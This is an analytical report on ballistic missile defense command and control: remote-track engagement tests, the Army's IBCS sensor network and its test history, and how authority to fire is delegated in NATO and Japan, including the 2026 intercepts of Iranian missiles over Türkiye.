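A crew can also use some of the gain to think. Each second of delay brings the intercept 1.5 kilometers closer to the ship. In the engage-on-remote case, a crew that took another 100 seconds to question the track could still hit the missile 510 kilometers from the ship, much farther out than in an ordinary engagement.

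### The test record

The United States has tried remote engagements in live intercept tests since at least 2011. These are the main ones:

| Date | Firing unit and interceptor | Target | Source of the track | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2011 | Destroyer USS O'Kane, SM-3 Block IA | Intermediate-range missile | AN/TPY-2 radar on Wake Island | Launch on remote | Hit |
| February 2013 | Cruiser USS Lake Erie, SM-3 Block IA | Medium-range missile | Two experimental tracking satellites | Launch on remote | Hit |
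| January 2018 | Aegis Ashore in Hawaii, SM-3 Block IIA | Intermediate-range missile | Remote sensors | Engage on remote | Miss |
| December 2018 | Aegis Ashore in Hawaii, SM-3 Block IIA | Intermediate-range missile | AN/TPY-2 radar and infrared satellites | Engage on remote | Hit |
| February 2020 | Patriot, two PAC-3 MSEs | Short-range missile | THAAD's radar | Launch on remote | Both missed |
| October 2020 | Patriot, two PAC-3 MSEs | Short-range missile | THAAD's radar | Launch on remote | Hit |
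| November 2020 | Destroyer USS John Finn, SM-3 Block IIA | Missile representing an ICBM | Remote sensors, through C2BMC | Engage on remote | Hit |

In the 2011 test, the radar on Wake Island sent its track to C2BMC, which passed it to the O'Kane. The destroyer fired about 11 minutes after the target's launch, and its own radar found the target later, according to DVIDS. The *Aegis FTM 15 Fact Sheet* states that the crew did not know in advance when the target would launch, but the scenario had already put the ship on alert for an attack.

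The Lake Erie used satellite data instead. It fired about five minutes after the target's launch, according to *Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense System Scores Another Hit* (2013). Lockheed Martin (2013) adds that the ship's radar had not yet detected the target. Army Recognition's *MDA test marks first time Aegis uses information from satellites to track* describes how Aegis guided the interceptor with the satellites' data until the radar took over.

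The first engage-on-remote attempt in the table failed because the interceptor's third-stage rocket motor did not ignite. DOT&E partly blamed ground tests that did not represent real operating conditions well enough. DOT&E reports that the December 2018 test succeeded with system tracks that C2BMC had built from radar and satellite data.

The November 2020 test was a much harder trial of the shared track. The John Finn, northeast of Hawaii, did not use its own sensors for targeting. Few sensors covered the target's path, so errors in the predicted track grew during the flight. Burgess (2020), in *MDA Admiral*, quotes Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the Missile Defense Agency, as saying that the interceptor would face "a lot of error" in the track when its seeker switched on. If the estimate of the target's speed is off by 10 meters per second and no sensor corrects it for 200 seconds,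 the target will be 2 kilometers from its predicted position. The interceptor had to find the target and correct its own course with small side-firing rockets.

Patriot's first attempt to use THAAD data, in October 2019, produced no result because the target went off course and safety officers destroyed it. In February 2020 the data transfer worked, but both interceptors missed. The Army had updated the missiles' software with a new process, and an error in that process kept their seekers from starting to search for the target. Laboratory checks before the flight missed the error because they used a different update process, according to DOT&E. After the Army corrected the process, Patriot hit its target in October 2020 at a longer distance than usual.

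In another test, FTT-21, THAAD's software calculated the firing solution for Patriot's PAC-3 MSE interceptors, communicated with a Patriot launcher and controlled several interceptors in flight, according to DVIDS. In such an arrangement, THAAD's crew would presumably approve the shot, even though the interceptor was designed for Patriot.

GMD's first salvo of two interceptors, in March 2019, used data from two radars, infrared satellites and C2BMC. In June 2025, the Long Range Discrimination Radar tracked its first ICBM-type target in a test without an interceptor. An older early warning radar nearby also tracked the target, and GMD used sensor data from the test for a simulated engagement, according to DVIDS's *Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) successfully tracks ballistic missile during test (FTX-26a)*.

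During the fighting between Iran and Israel in 2025, forward-based AN/TPY-2 radars tracked Iranian missiles in large raids. DOT&E also credits C2BMC with passing threat information between units in demanding real-world conditions. DOT&E does not say whether any American unit launched an interceptor using remote data alone.

Five of the seven live attempts in the table succeeded, and the interceptors caused both failures. This is good evidence that the data links work against a single target. The tests show little about how crews would handle a bad track, because each test had a real missile to shoot at. A crew that fired without questioning the data would have done as well as one that examined it carefully.

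### What the firing crew can still check

In an ordinary engagement, the ship's radar gives the crew some evidence before launch that the target exists, but with launch on remote the crew gets that evidence after launch. In the February 2020 test, Patriot received THAAD's track, worked out a firing solution and launched. Its radar detected the target and matched it to THAAD's track only after the launch, according to DefenseMirror's *U.S. Patriot, THAAD Missile Systems Integration Tests Failed*.

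This late check is still useful if the crew can destroy the interceptor in flight. In the launch-on-remote example, the ship's radar finds the target 20 seconds before the collision at the farthest intercept. If the crew fires later, for an intercept at 400 kilometers, it has 67 seconds. A cautious commander might accept the closer intercept to gain that time, unless a second shot seemed more valuable. Engage on remote may provide no such check. If the target is never within view of the ship's radar, its absence from the screen is no evidence that the remote track is false.

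The crew also needs to know whether the remote track comes from fresh measurements. When a missile leaves an Aegis ship's radar coverage, the ship keeps reporting a predicted track with growing errors, according to the U.S. Army. That prediction may be accurate enough to help another radar search for the missile but not to justify firing. A crew member who sees only a moving symbol could easily mistake a predicted track for a measured one.

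### Who is responsible for a shared track

Remote engagement divides the work behind one shot among people who may never speak to each other. In a case like the 2011 test, a sensor manager chooses where an Army radar searches, C2BMC's software combines the data, and a Navy crew fires. The radar and the ship may belong to different combatant commands. If the ship shoots at something harmless, its captain is accountable for the launch, but the mistake may have begun in a search plan or software that the captain could not examine.

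DOT&E describes the O'Kane as "set up with remote engagements authorized" for that test. Someone had therefore decided before the launch that the ship could fire on another unit's data. In combat, such a setting would be a rule approved in advance. Whoever approves it agrees to rely on sensor data and operators' judgments that they have not yet seen. The later decision to fire on a particular track is a separate approval, and it is limited by the quality of that data.

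Relying on another unit's sensor data also makes the ship dependent on communications. Williams warned in 2011 that existing networks were limiting the Navy's options for commanding missile defense, and called for a network that had backups and could survive attack. Until a ship has such a network, a captain who loses the link mid-battle may be left with the 40-second window of an ordinary engagement.

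### Shared errors and independent views

Combining tracks can correct one sensor's mistake, but it can also spread a mistake to every unit that uses the result. If the software merges two warheads into one track, several crews may plan for one target too few. If it treats one warhead as two, they may waste interceptors. Someone who broke into the network could do similar damage by altering a real track, for example by moving its predicted impact point from a city to the sea.

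The United States doesn't know how well the whole system would withstand such an intrusion. Testers examined the cyber defenses of C2BMC in October 2024 and of an AN/TPY-2 radar in July 2025, but DOT&E warns in its fiscal year 2025 report that nobody has rigorously tested the system as a whole in realistic conditions. Tests of individual parts can't show whether a false track planted in one of them would lead a crew elsewhere to fire. DOT&E also still lists coordinating engagements between the weapon systems among its top five concerns, and this coordination matters more when several units can fire on the same track.

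Remote sensors can nevertheless make a decision safer, because a satellite and a radar are unlikely to produce the same error. Suppose each produces a false missile track on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both do so on the same day about once in a million days. But if the software that combines their data creates a convincing false track once in 10,000 days, that shared fault is 100 times as likely as two separate false alarms. Adding a third sensor would not remove the shared fault, because its data would pass through the same software.

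The crew therefore gets more protection if it can see the separate sensor reports as well as the combined track. Commanders could require reports from two different kinds of sensor before a crew engages on remote, and use some of the extra minutes to wait for the second one. That rule would be easy to follow in the example above, but much harder when a Patriot battery uses THAAD's track of a short-range missile, because the whole flight lasts only a few minutes and even earlier data leaves little time to wait.

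Refusing all remote shots would also be risky. A ship that waited for its own radar would protect a strip less than half as wide, and a missile passing outside it might reach a city without any interceptor having been fired. The crew could engage such a missile only by trusting another unit's track.

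## IBCS: any sensor, best shooter

The destroyer O'Kane could fire on another unit's track only after someone had authorized remote engagements, but Army units with IBCS normally fire on shared tracks. A traditional Patriot battery depends on its own radar and control station. If that radar breaks down, the launchers have little targeting data, even when other radars nearby can detect the target. IBCS puts radars, launchers and command posts on one network so that any connected radar can support any connected launcher, hence the slogan "any sensor, best shooter".

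### The parts of the network

Soldiers watch the air picture, direct the radars and manage engagements from workstations in a command post called an engagement operations center. Interface kits connect equipment that was not designed to share data, such as Patriot radars and the Sentinel, a smaller Army radar that looks for aircraft and cruise missiles. Mobile relays extend the network to distant sites. A radar or launcher joins the network through an operations center or a relay, according to DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, which covers fiscal year 2023.

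Using different radars together helps because one Patriot radar can't watch for high and low targets at once, as Breaking Defense's *IBCS Defeats 2 Missiles in Flight* (2020) explains. Commanders can also place a Sentinel radar ahead of the launchers. From 30 kilometers ahead, it can detect a low-flying cruise missile about 30 kilometers farther out than a radar beside the launchers can, which gives the crew two more minutes if the missile flies at 250 meters per second. A ballistic missile falling at 1,500 meters per second covers that distance in 20 seconds, and the curve of the Earth hides it less. The network therefore adds much more decision time against cruise missiles than against short-range ballistic missiles, which give Patriot crews the least time to decide.

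### How several radars make one track

To form a composite track, software converts each radar's reports to a common map and clock, then matches and combines them much as C2BMC does. The standard method gives the more precise measurement more weight. If two independent measurements of a position have typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the combined error is:

**σ = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)**

Radars usually measure distance much better than direction. For example, a radar accurate to 10 meters in distance and 0.1 degree in direction has a sideways error of about 175 meters at a range of 100 kilometers. If a second, similar radar sees the target from a right angle to the first, its distance measurement gives the target's position along that sideways line to within 10 meters. Combining the two radars' measurements reduces the sideways error to just under 10 meters.

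The formula works only if the errors are random. If soldiers set up one radar with its heading half a degree off, every position it reports at 100 kilometers will be wrong by almost 900 meters. The software may then shift an accurate track to the wrong position or show one aircraft as two.

### One engagement

Suppose two Patriot batteries share a network and a ballistic missile is heading for a port between them. An engagement would go roughly like this:

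1. Both radars report the missile. The software forms a composite track, classifies the object and predicts where it will land.
2. The software compares the launchers that could reach the missile in time and proposes one, along with a number of interceptors. The best launcher may belong to the battery farther from the port.
3. An operator with engagement authority approves the shot. If commanders have chosen automatic fire for ballistic missiles, the software proceeds unless someone stops it.
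4. The launch command travels over the network. While the interceptor flies, the network supplies target updates from whichever radars have the best view, until the interceptor's own seeker takes over.
5. The radars look for signs of a hit, and the software counts the interceptors that remain.

The Pentagon's descriptions of the third step, in which soldiers "monitor and direct" engagements, fit either arrangement. In the first, a person who approves a single shot also accepts the software's choice of launcher and radars, and the soldiers who look after the launcher may have no say. In the second, a person approves a state of the system, which can cover much more on a network than it did in an old Patriot battery. A mistaken setting in the old system put one battery's interceptors at risk, but on a shared network it could affect every launcher the setting covers.

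The network could also help forces attack missile launchers on the ground. According to the U.S. Army's *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires*, prototypes have linked air defense tracks to long-range artillery and missiles. An incoming missile's path points back to its launcher, so a crew could pass that location on within seconds. But permission to intercept the missile does not cover a strike on the launch site, where an error might kill people on the ground.

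### Where authority can sit

Batteries and battalions use the same type of operations center. The U.S. Army's *PC the 'ideal environment' to experiment with, grow AMD capabilities* describes IBCS as the planned replacement for command posts up to brigade and theater air defense headquarters.

A battery and its battalion use common equipment and data, so the battalion already has the track and the controls, and moving engagement authority to it should be technically easy. But being technically able to fire does not give the battalion the authority to do so.

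This flexibility would have been useful after the friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003. A commander could have moved decisions about aircraft to the battalion and left ballistic missiles to the batteries, without adding a round of voice calls to every shot. If an attack destroyed the battalion's center, a battery could take the decisions back. But frequent transfers create a new risk that crews at two centers will each believe the other is responsible for a target. A permission held in software is harder to see than a turned key on a launcher, so every crew's screen would have to show clearly who may fire at what.

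Early tests exposed problems with this kind of coordination. In 2016, DOT&E found that soldiers could not coordinate effectively with the people who held engagement and identification authority, partly because the software worked poorly across several levels of command. In 2020, according to DOT&E, operations centers that were supposed to share one air picture saw different ones in some events. A battalion officer's approval of a shot adds little protection if the officer and the battery see different pictures.

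### The failed test of 2016

The Army's first test with ordinary soldiers ran from March through May 2016. It consisted of three 72-hour periods of continuous operation, two missile flight tests and a series of simulated battles. The Army went ahead although DOT&E had warned that the system was immature.

| Measure | Required | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between system aborts, before the test | 31 hours | 6 to 8 hours |
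| Chance of running 72 hours without an abort, during the test | 90% | 6% |
| Operations center's running time without a serious failure | Up to 446 hours | Up to 16 hours |

Workstations slowed down or froze, and half the repairs took more than about 13 minutes, long enough to miss a dozen engagements if each allows 55 seconds, as in the earlier Patriot example. For most of the continuous operations, screens showed several false tracks when only one test aircraft was flying. When a relay failed, operators lost the use of the radar or launcher connected through it. The Pentagon put the production decision on hold.

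### Later tests, with jamming

A second user test, from July to September 2020, went much better. In its first flight test, soldiers ran ten radars, launchers and operations centers spread over 50 kilometers of New Mexico desert, according to Breaking Defense's *IBCS* (2020). Jamming knocked out one of the seven relays, and the network routed data around it. The soldiers shot down two drones standing in for cruise missiles.

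They fired one interceptor at each drone, although Army doctrine called for two. Army officials said the earlier and better track made this safe. Two hits are weak evidence for that, because interceptors that work 70 percent of the time would also hit twice in a row in about half of such tests. A single interceptor would need to work 91 percent of the time to do as well as two 70 percent interceptors fired at the same target.

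A week later the soldiers hit a cruise missile target and a ballistic missile target almost simultaneously, this time without jamming. Crews also spent three weeks on simulated attacks with hundreds of threats, and the officers in charge told Breaking Defense that both the system and the soldiers had coped. DOT&E agreed that the software was more stable than in 2016, but found that flaws in the programs simulating Patriot's radars and launchers made the system's effectiveness hard to judge. DOT&E staff could not watch the test because of pandemic travel restrictions.

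The jamming in 2020 hit a relay, while a test in July 2021 targeted the radars. One drone tried to disrupt them while another flew an attack path, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) Flight Test* (2021). The network combined data from a Patriot radar, two Sentinels, a Marine Corps radar and two F-35 fighters, and soldiers identified the attacking drone and destroyed it with one PAC-3. Radars are harder to jam when they are in different places and use different frequencies. The Army did not report whether any single radar lost track of the drone, so it is unclear how much the crew needed the other radars.

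The main operational test began in August 2021 and ended in October 2022. It included simulated battles, long periods of tracking live aircraft, three flight tests and an attack by a team of hackers. DOT&E judged the test adequate but classified its findings on how well the system worked. In April 2023 the Pentagon approved full-rate production, with the system released at first only to a test battalion in the United States. A year later DOT&E was still urging the Army to complete and demonstrate the corrections it had recommended.

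A follow-on test started in June 2025. Sherman (2025) reported in *IBCS coordinates cruise missile intercepts in key follow-on operational test* that soldiers intercepted two maneuvering cruise missiles in October. The simulations again caused problems. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the program could not fix all their faults before the test began, which delayed any verdict on effectiveness until at least early 2026.

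Northrop Grumman, the manufacturer, counted 34 consecutive successful flight tests and 44 intercepts by July 2026, in a press release carried by WebWire's *Tested and Trusted*. This is strong evidence that the network can connect a radar to a launcher and hit a target. However, the published tests involved one or two targets at a time, mostly imitation cruise missiles. Only simulation can show how a crew would handle a large ballistic missile raid, and the simulations have been the weakest part of the evidence since 2020.

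### Fielding in Poland, the United States and Guam

Poland was the first foreign country to make full use of IBCS. In 2024 it signed a $2.5 billion deal for the system to run both its medium-range and short-range air defenses, according to the news site Notes from Poland. A Polish squadron held a live-fire test in 2025, and that December the government declared its Patriots with IBCS fully operational. Poland set the milestones itself, according to the U.S. Army's *Republic of Poland declares Full Operational Capability of IBCS-enabled PATRIOT AMD system* (2025), so the declaration is a statement of readiness rather than an independent test result.

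American fielding has been slower. Northrop Grumman said in July 2026 that IBCS was in the field for U.S. commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. That September, Shephard's *Northrop Grumman pushing ahead with smaller Integrated Battle Command System* described it as still "being introduced" to American forces.

On Guam, the Army plans to use IBCS with a newer radar and a newer launcher. The radar, LTAMDS, covers all directions at once and will replace Patriot's. The Army planned to send two prototypes to the island in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. DOT&E's *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)* rates the radar "not currently suitable" because it broke down too often and took too long to set up and pack. DOT&E also lacked the data to judge how well it works against ballistic missiles. The launcher is for use against cruise missiles and drones. In a 2024 demonstration,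 frequent communications faults between the launcher and its operations center disrupted simulated missions, according to DOT&E.

Links beyond the Army's own equipment are less mature. *US Army to test missile defense command system with THAAD weapon* (Judson, 2024) reported plans for a trial with THAAD. *In IBCS Test, Patriot, F-35s Intercept Cruise Missile Target* (Dahlgren, 2021) explains that the 2021 flight test also demonstrated a connection to Cooperative Engagement Capability, the network through which Navy ships share radar data. This connection could provide a route to Aegis.

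### Does a better picture lead to better decisions?

Northrop Grumman claims that IBCS gives soldiers more time and prevents friendly fire. The reasoning is sound but incomplete. If a false track like the one of April 2003 appeared today, a crew could check whether a second radar had detected the same missile. The crew would learn little from this check if the second radar was a Sentinel and the supposed missile was above its coverage, so the screen would also have to show each radar's coverage.

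How much a second radar helps depends on what causes the labeling errors. In the earlier hypothetical campaign, about 9 percent of the tracks labeled as missiles were friendly aircraft. If a second radar exposed nine out of ten of these errors and never cast doubt on a real missile, the share would fall to 1 percent. But if half the errors came from the software that classifies every composite track, more radars would not expose those, and the share would fall only to about 5 percent. Every operations center runs the same software, so a crew at another center would probably see the same wrong label.

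With IBCS, two crews may agree only because they are looking at the same composite track, so an error in that track can mislead both. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and it is the network's main drawback. Older Patriot batteries could make different mistakes at the same moment, and their disagreement sometimes gave a battalion a reason to hesitate.

IBCS could reduce or increase operators' workload. A clean picture with one symbol per object spares them from matching tracks by hand. It also allows one crew to be responsible for more launchers and a larger area, and commanders who are short of soldiers will be tempted to arrange crews that way. If one crew took over the 55-second decisions of two batteries during a raid, each decision would get half the attention, however good the tracks were.

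The software's proposals may also become harder to question. A Patriot operator used to know which radar and launchers were involved in a shot. When IBCS proposes a distant launcher, the nearer one may have a poor angle, be short of interceptors or have dropped off the network. An operator with seconds left can't work out which. It would help if IBCS showed the main reason for its choice and the next-best option. This will matter more if Northrop Grumman succeeds in improving the system's artificial intelligence, as Shephard reports it plans to do.

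A fair test of the friendly-fire claim would put crews through the same mix of missiles, friendly aircraft and false tracks on both IBCS and the old Patriot stations, then count the mistaken shots on each. DOT&E's unclassified reports contain no such count. The claim is plausible for errors that begin in a single radar, but unproven for errors that begin in the shared software or with a tired crew.

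## Shared authority in NATO and Japan

IBCS usually connects the radars and launchers of one country's army. In NATO, the radar, the interceptor and the city under attack may belong to three different countries, so governments have to agree beforehand who may fire to defend whom. Japan commands all its own ships and batteries, but Japanese law limits most interceptor launches to the defense of Japan.

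### Consent from 32 governments

The North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, decides by consensus among 32 members, which takes too long to do while a missile is in flight. If each ambassador took 20 seconds to agree in turn, the process would take 640 seconds, longer than a missile from western Iran needs to reach southern Türkiye. The Council therefore approves defense plans and rules of engagement in advance, and commanders act within them. According to NATO, a policy committee under the Council advises it on missile defense, and NATO's military authorities develop the doctrine.

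NATO (2025) states that "national authority to defend Allies is assigned to NATO on a permanent basis". The Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), who is always an American and also heads U.S. European Command, holds that authority. Below SACEUR, Allied Air Command at Ramstein, Germany, runs air and missile defense. A missile defense command element connected to members' sensors and interceptors has worked there since 2012, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported at the time.

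Consent given in advance can become outdated. In March 2026 the current SACEUR, General Alexus Grynkewich, told senators that NATO was rewriting its standing air and missile defense plan for the first time in decades, according to DefenseScoop's *NATO rewriting integrated air defense plans for the first time in decades* (2026). NATO had already begun shooting down Iranian missiles by then.

### What passes to NATO and what stays national

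A country that assigns a unit to NATO always keeps what NATO calls full command. It pays and disciplines the crew, and it can withdraw the unit. The NATO commander receives only operational command or control, which is the power to give the unit tasks and direct it.

An American Patriot battery at Gaziantep, in southern Türkiye, passed to NATO command at 10:00 on February 5, 2013 (NATO, 2013). NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) held operational command of the batteries that five allies sent to Türkiye and delegated responsibility for them to the alliance's air command at Ramstein, Germany, according to NATO's *Augmentation of Turkey's Air Defence* (2016).

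| Asset | Who owns and operates it | What NATO has | What stays national |
|---|---|---|---|
| AN/TPY-2 radar at Kürecik, Türkiye | United States | Operational control since May 2012 | American ownership; a Turkish officer commands the base |
| Aegis Ashore, Romania | United States | A place in NATO's missile defense since May 2016 | American command and control under a treaty; Romanian sovereignty over the base |
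| Aegis Ashore, Poland | United States | A place in NATO's missile defense since 2024 | American crew and interceptors; Polish territory |
| American destroyers based at Rota, Spain | United States | Their help when Washington makes them available | Where they sail and which other tasks they take on |
| Patriot batteries lent to Türkiye | The lending country | Operational command, delegated to Ramstein | The right to withdraw them or limit their use |

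President Barack Obama ordered the radar's transfer to NATO. According to a White House fact sheet quoted in Dünya's *NATO declares missile shield interim capacity is fully operational*, he did so because NATO's first command and control procedures were in place. American soldiers still operate the radar, according to Army Technology.

The US Department of State's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Romania* (2011) gives the United States "exclusive command and control" of the missile defense system at Deveselu, Romania. The site also comes under NATO, and the treaty requires the two governments to take the arrangements for using the interceptors through the Council and its committees, so that they match NATO policy. The most natural reading is that NATO decides when the site should fire and at what, while only Americans can make it fire. Washington could legally refuse a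 NATO request, and no provision in the treaty's command article gives Romania a veto over a launch. Romania has a right to prompt information about the missiles that the system tracks, where they came from, where they will land and which ones the site engages. It can also ask for consultations, including on the consequences of a launch from its soil.

The ships are the part of the arrangement that NATO controls least. NATO's rules can permit them to fire, but the Pentagon decides where they are deployed. The Rota destroyers also defend Israel, which is not a NATO member. In the summer of 2026, five months into a war with Iran, Grynkewich warned the Pentagon that without another destroyer he would have to put the defense of the U.S. homeland ahead of Israel's, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. general warns Pentagon he lacks sufficient forces to protect Israel* (2026). At the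 time, two of the five Rota ships were in the Mediterranean and three were in port.

NATO does not publish the rank or post of the person who orders an interceptor launch. The delegation of authority for the batteries in Türkiye suggests that this person is at Ramstein or a lower level of command. It is unclear whether an officer at Ramstein must approve each shot or a ship's captain may fire under standing rules unless the command at Ramstein objects.

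### Four missiles from Iran

On March 4, 2026, Iran fired a ballistic missile that crossed Iraq and Syria toward southern Türkiye. An American destroyer in the Mediterranean shot it down as part of NATO's defenses, according to CNN sources cited in *US destroyer shoots down Iranian missile heading for Türkiye* (Kutielieva and Petrenko, 2026). NATO personnel took less than ten minutes to identify the missile, confirm its path, alert defenses on land and at sea, and launch an interceptor, according to a statement from SACEUR's headquarters, *NATO Increases Alliance-Wide Ballistic Missile Defence Posture* (SHAPE, 2026).

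Immediately after the intercept, the head of Allied Air Command raised the missile defense posture across the alliance and recommended keeping it there. SACEUR agreed, and the Council backed the decision the next day. NATO (2026) reported that the allies condemned the attack and praised the intercept at that meeting. The report of the meeting doesn't mention Article 5, the treaty clause on collective defense, and the ship had fired without waiting for anyone to invoke it.

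Three more intercepts followed that month. American destroyers fired SM-3s in the first three of the four intercepts, according to Business Insider's *US Navy destroyers are firing top interceptors to bring down Iranian missiles* (2026). Reuters' *Turkey says NATO defences downed fourth inbound Iranian missile* (2026) reports that the fourth missile had entered Turkish airspace before NATO forces hit it.

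These intercepts are good evidence that advance consent works fast enough, at least for one missile at a time. They are weaker evidence about shared command, because Türkiye wanted the protection and, at least three times, an American ship fired an American interceptor in a theater where one American general heads both chains of command. The Turkish government called it a NATO intercept, while an American military source called it a U.S. Navy shot, according to Turkish Minute (2026). Both descriptions may be right, because no one had to choose between them.

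The target of the first missile is disputed. The American source said it was Incirlik, an air base in southern Türkiye. According to The Daily Beast, a Turkish official told the news agency AFP that the missile was probably meant for a military site in Cyprus and had veered off course. Cyprus is outside NATO, whose missile defense covers the populations, territory and forces of its European members. If the official was right, the missile may have come under NATO's rules only when its predicted impact point moved to Türkiye. Under a rule based on the impact point, the crew does not have to guess what Iran intended.

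Governments kept much more of the decision to engage aircraft and drones until July 2026, when allies agreed to turn their Baltic air policing mission into an air defense mission. Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission* reports that engagement authority moves from national capitals to SACEUR, who delegates it to the pilot through an operations center at Uedem, Germany. Countries may still set national limits, called caveats, on how NATO can use their jets. Before the summit, DroneXL (2026) reported a proposal to let SACEUR also move weapons and set alert levels without formal approval from each capital. Missile defense seems to have worked partly this way already, since the air commander raised its alert level on March 4 before the Council met.

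### A missile bound for another ally

A missile fired from northwestern Iran at Ramstein itself, about 3,300 kilometers away, would fly for nearly 14 minutes by the earlier formula. It would pass close to the mouth of the Danube and then over Hungary and Austria. The site in Romania may be best placed to stop it.

1. Satellites report the launch, and the radar at Kürecik tracks the missile. The United States owns the radar and Türkiye owns the ground under it, but neither government has to release the data, because NATO already has operational control.
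2. Software predicts an impact in Germany. This brings the missile under the plan that the Council has approved, and nobody calls Berlin.
3. Commanders choose between Deveselu and any destroyer in range.
4. The American crew at Deveselu launches. The treaty limits the site to self-defense but includes collective self-defense, so a shot to protect Germany is lawful. Romania consented to such shots in 2011, when it signed.
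5. Romania receives the track and news of the engagement as it happens, and can ask for consultations later.

Austria lies under the missile's path, but it is not in NATO and has no part in this shared authority. The interceptor's kill vehicle is much lighter than a warhead, so most of the wreckage continues roughly along the missile's path, but pieces that lose speed fall short. If the collision happens halfway along the path, a fragment that loses 40 percent of its forward speed lands about 650 kilometers before Ramstein, near Vienna.

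A commander could reduce that risk only by choosing a different intercept point, and few are available within one engagement window. Almost any government would accept the debris to stop a live warhead from landing in Germany, but the choice is harder if the missile seems unlikely to hit anything. When NATO intercepted two missiles in defense of Turkey, the wreckage fell in Turkey itself. Debris from the March 4 intercept landed in Dörtyol, in Hatay province, without hurting anyone, and Turkish soldiers searched a field in Diyarbakir after the other intercept five days later.

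### Japan's two routes to a destruction order

Japan's constitution renounces war, and its governments have looked for a specific legal basis for each kind of military action. The usual basis for fighting is a defense operation order under Article 76 of the Self-Defense Forces Law, which normally needs approval from the Diet, Japan's parliament. Getting that approval would take far too long if a missile arrived without warning, so in 2005 the Diet created a separate procedure, now Article 82-3 of the same law. It treats an incoming missile more as a danger to public safety than as an act of war. It also covers other falling objects that could do serious damage, such as a failed space rocket, but not aircraft.

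Under the first route, the defense minister sees a risk that a missile will come toward Japan and, with the prime minister's approval, orders the forces to destroy it if it does. The second route is for emergencies that leave no time to get this approval. The minister draws up emergency procedures, which the prime minister approves. The minister can then issue the order before any missile appears, and must set how long it lasts.

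Under both routes, units may destroy only an object that is flying toward Japan, and only above Japanese territory or the high seas. The prime minister must promptly report the outcome of any action to the Diet. The second route is a clear case of pre-delegation: the prime minister approves a set of rules, the minister authorizes the forces to fire under them, and no politician approves each shot.

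Japan first used the second route in March 2009, before a North Korean rocket launch. The day before the launch, the government wrongly told the public that the rocket had taken off. A Japanese radar had detected something else, and an officer had mistakenly reported that a satellite warning had also come in. Officials withdrew the announcement within minutes, and nobody fired. The rocket crossed northern Japan the next day, and the forces let it pass because it wasn't going to land there. In both cases, the order allowed the forces to fire but did not require them to, and people or software still had to identify a real missile heading for Japan.

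At first, ministers issued these orders when they expected a launch. North Korea's mobile launchers made launches harder to predict, and in August 2016 a missile landed in Japan's exclusive economic zone with no order in force. Within days the government moved to a standing order, which it has since renewed about every three months. The expiry date helps prevent the order from staying in force after the reasons for it have gone. But after dozens of renewals, the government may renew it with very little thought, and it doesn't publish the text for others to question.

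### Who commands the ships and batteries

Japan's Maritime Self-Defense Force has eight Aegis destroyers with SM-3 interceptors, and the Air Self-Defense Force operates the Patriot batteries. For years, a destruction order put both under a joint task force led by the head of the Air Defense Command, whose computer network connects the radars and weapons.

In March 2025 Japan created a permanent Joint Operations Command in Tokyo with a staff of about 240. Its commander leads operations by all three services and answers to the defense minister. Previously the chief of the Joint Staff had to both advise the government and carry out its orders, which would have been difficult for one officer during an attack. The new commander can coordinate a ship and a missile battery without assembling a task force. But air defense headquarters still has the specialists and the tracking data, and the government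 has not said publicly which of the two headquarters would direct an individual shot.

Japan does not place its units under foreign command. Japanese forces and American forces in Japan share data and plans but have separate chains of command, so an American destroyer off Japan operates under American command.

### A missile bound for Guam or Hawaii

In August 2017, North Korea threatened to fire four missiles into the sea near Guam, an American island with large military bases. It said the missiles would cross the Japanese prefectures of Shimane, Hiroshima and Kochi and fly 3,356.7 kilometers in 1,065 seconds. Japan moved Patriot batteries to the area in case anything fell there. Suppose North Korea fires one missile at Guam itself, and a Japanese destroyer in the Sea of Japan can intercept it.

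As long as the missile works properly, the standing order gives the captain no authority under Article 82-3, because the missile is not flying toward Japan. If an engine failed and the predicted impact point moved to Hiroshima, the captain would have authority immediately.

If North Korea is also attacking Japan, the government can order a defense operation for Japan's own sake, and stopping a missile aimed at the American forces that are helping to defend it is much easier to justify. If only Guam is under attack, Japan needs the security legislation that the Diet passed in 2015. An expert panel under Prime Minister Shinzo Abe had studied the case of a missile bound for the United States as early as 2007, when the government still held that the constitution ruled out collective self-defense. The 2015 legislation permits it in a "survival-threatening situation", under three conditions:

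- An attack on a country with close ties to Japan has occurred, and it threatens Japan's survival and clearly endangers its people's basic rights.
- There is no other appropriate way to repel the attack.
- Japan uses no more force than necessary.

The cabinet must decide that the first condition holds and adopt a response plan, and the prime minister then orders a defense operation. The Diet approves the operation beforehand, or afterward in an emergency. In 2017 Defense Minister Itsunori Onodera told a Diet committee that an attack on Guam could qualify, arguing that Japan depends on American striking power for deterrence. This was his opinion about a possible case, and a future cabinet would have to make its own finding. Losing a radar on Guam is a less obvious threat to Japan's survival than losing the whole base.

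Ministers would have 1,065 seconds for all this, minus the time for detection, tracking and the interceptor's flight. If those took 400 seconds, ministers would have 11 minutes to meet, agree that Japan's survival was at stake and get an order to the ship. The order would probably arrive too late to intercept the first missile.

Japan's government cannot easily authorize the defense of an ally in advance. An Article 76 order for Japan's own defense can come when an attack is clearly imminent, but for an ally's defense the attack must already have occurred. A missile's launch might count as the start of an attack, so Japan might not have to wait for the explosion. But it cannot authorize its ships to defend Guam before North Korea acts. If a second salvo came an hour later, the order could be in place by then.

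The missile may also be too high to intercept. It would cross Japan at an altitude of hundreds of kilometers, far above Patriot's range and perhaps above that of older SM-3s, though the SM-3 Block IIA, which Japan and the United States developed together, has a better chance of reaching it. A missile bound for Hawaii would be harder to intercept, because a ship off Japan would have to hit it while it was still climbing away at great speed. The John Finn hit its ICBM-type target near the end of the target's flight, from a position northeast of Hawaii.

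Japan's most useful contribution to defending Hawaii is therefore probably an early radar track of the missile. Japanese officials have treated general sharing of sensor data as lawful in peacetime, but have suggested that telling another force to fire at a particular bearing and elevation could amount to taking part in its use of force. A Japanese radar track that an American ship uses to fire comes quite close to such an instruction, even though no Japanese officer gives an order.

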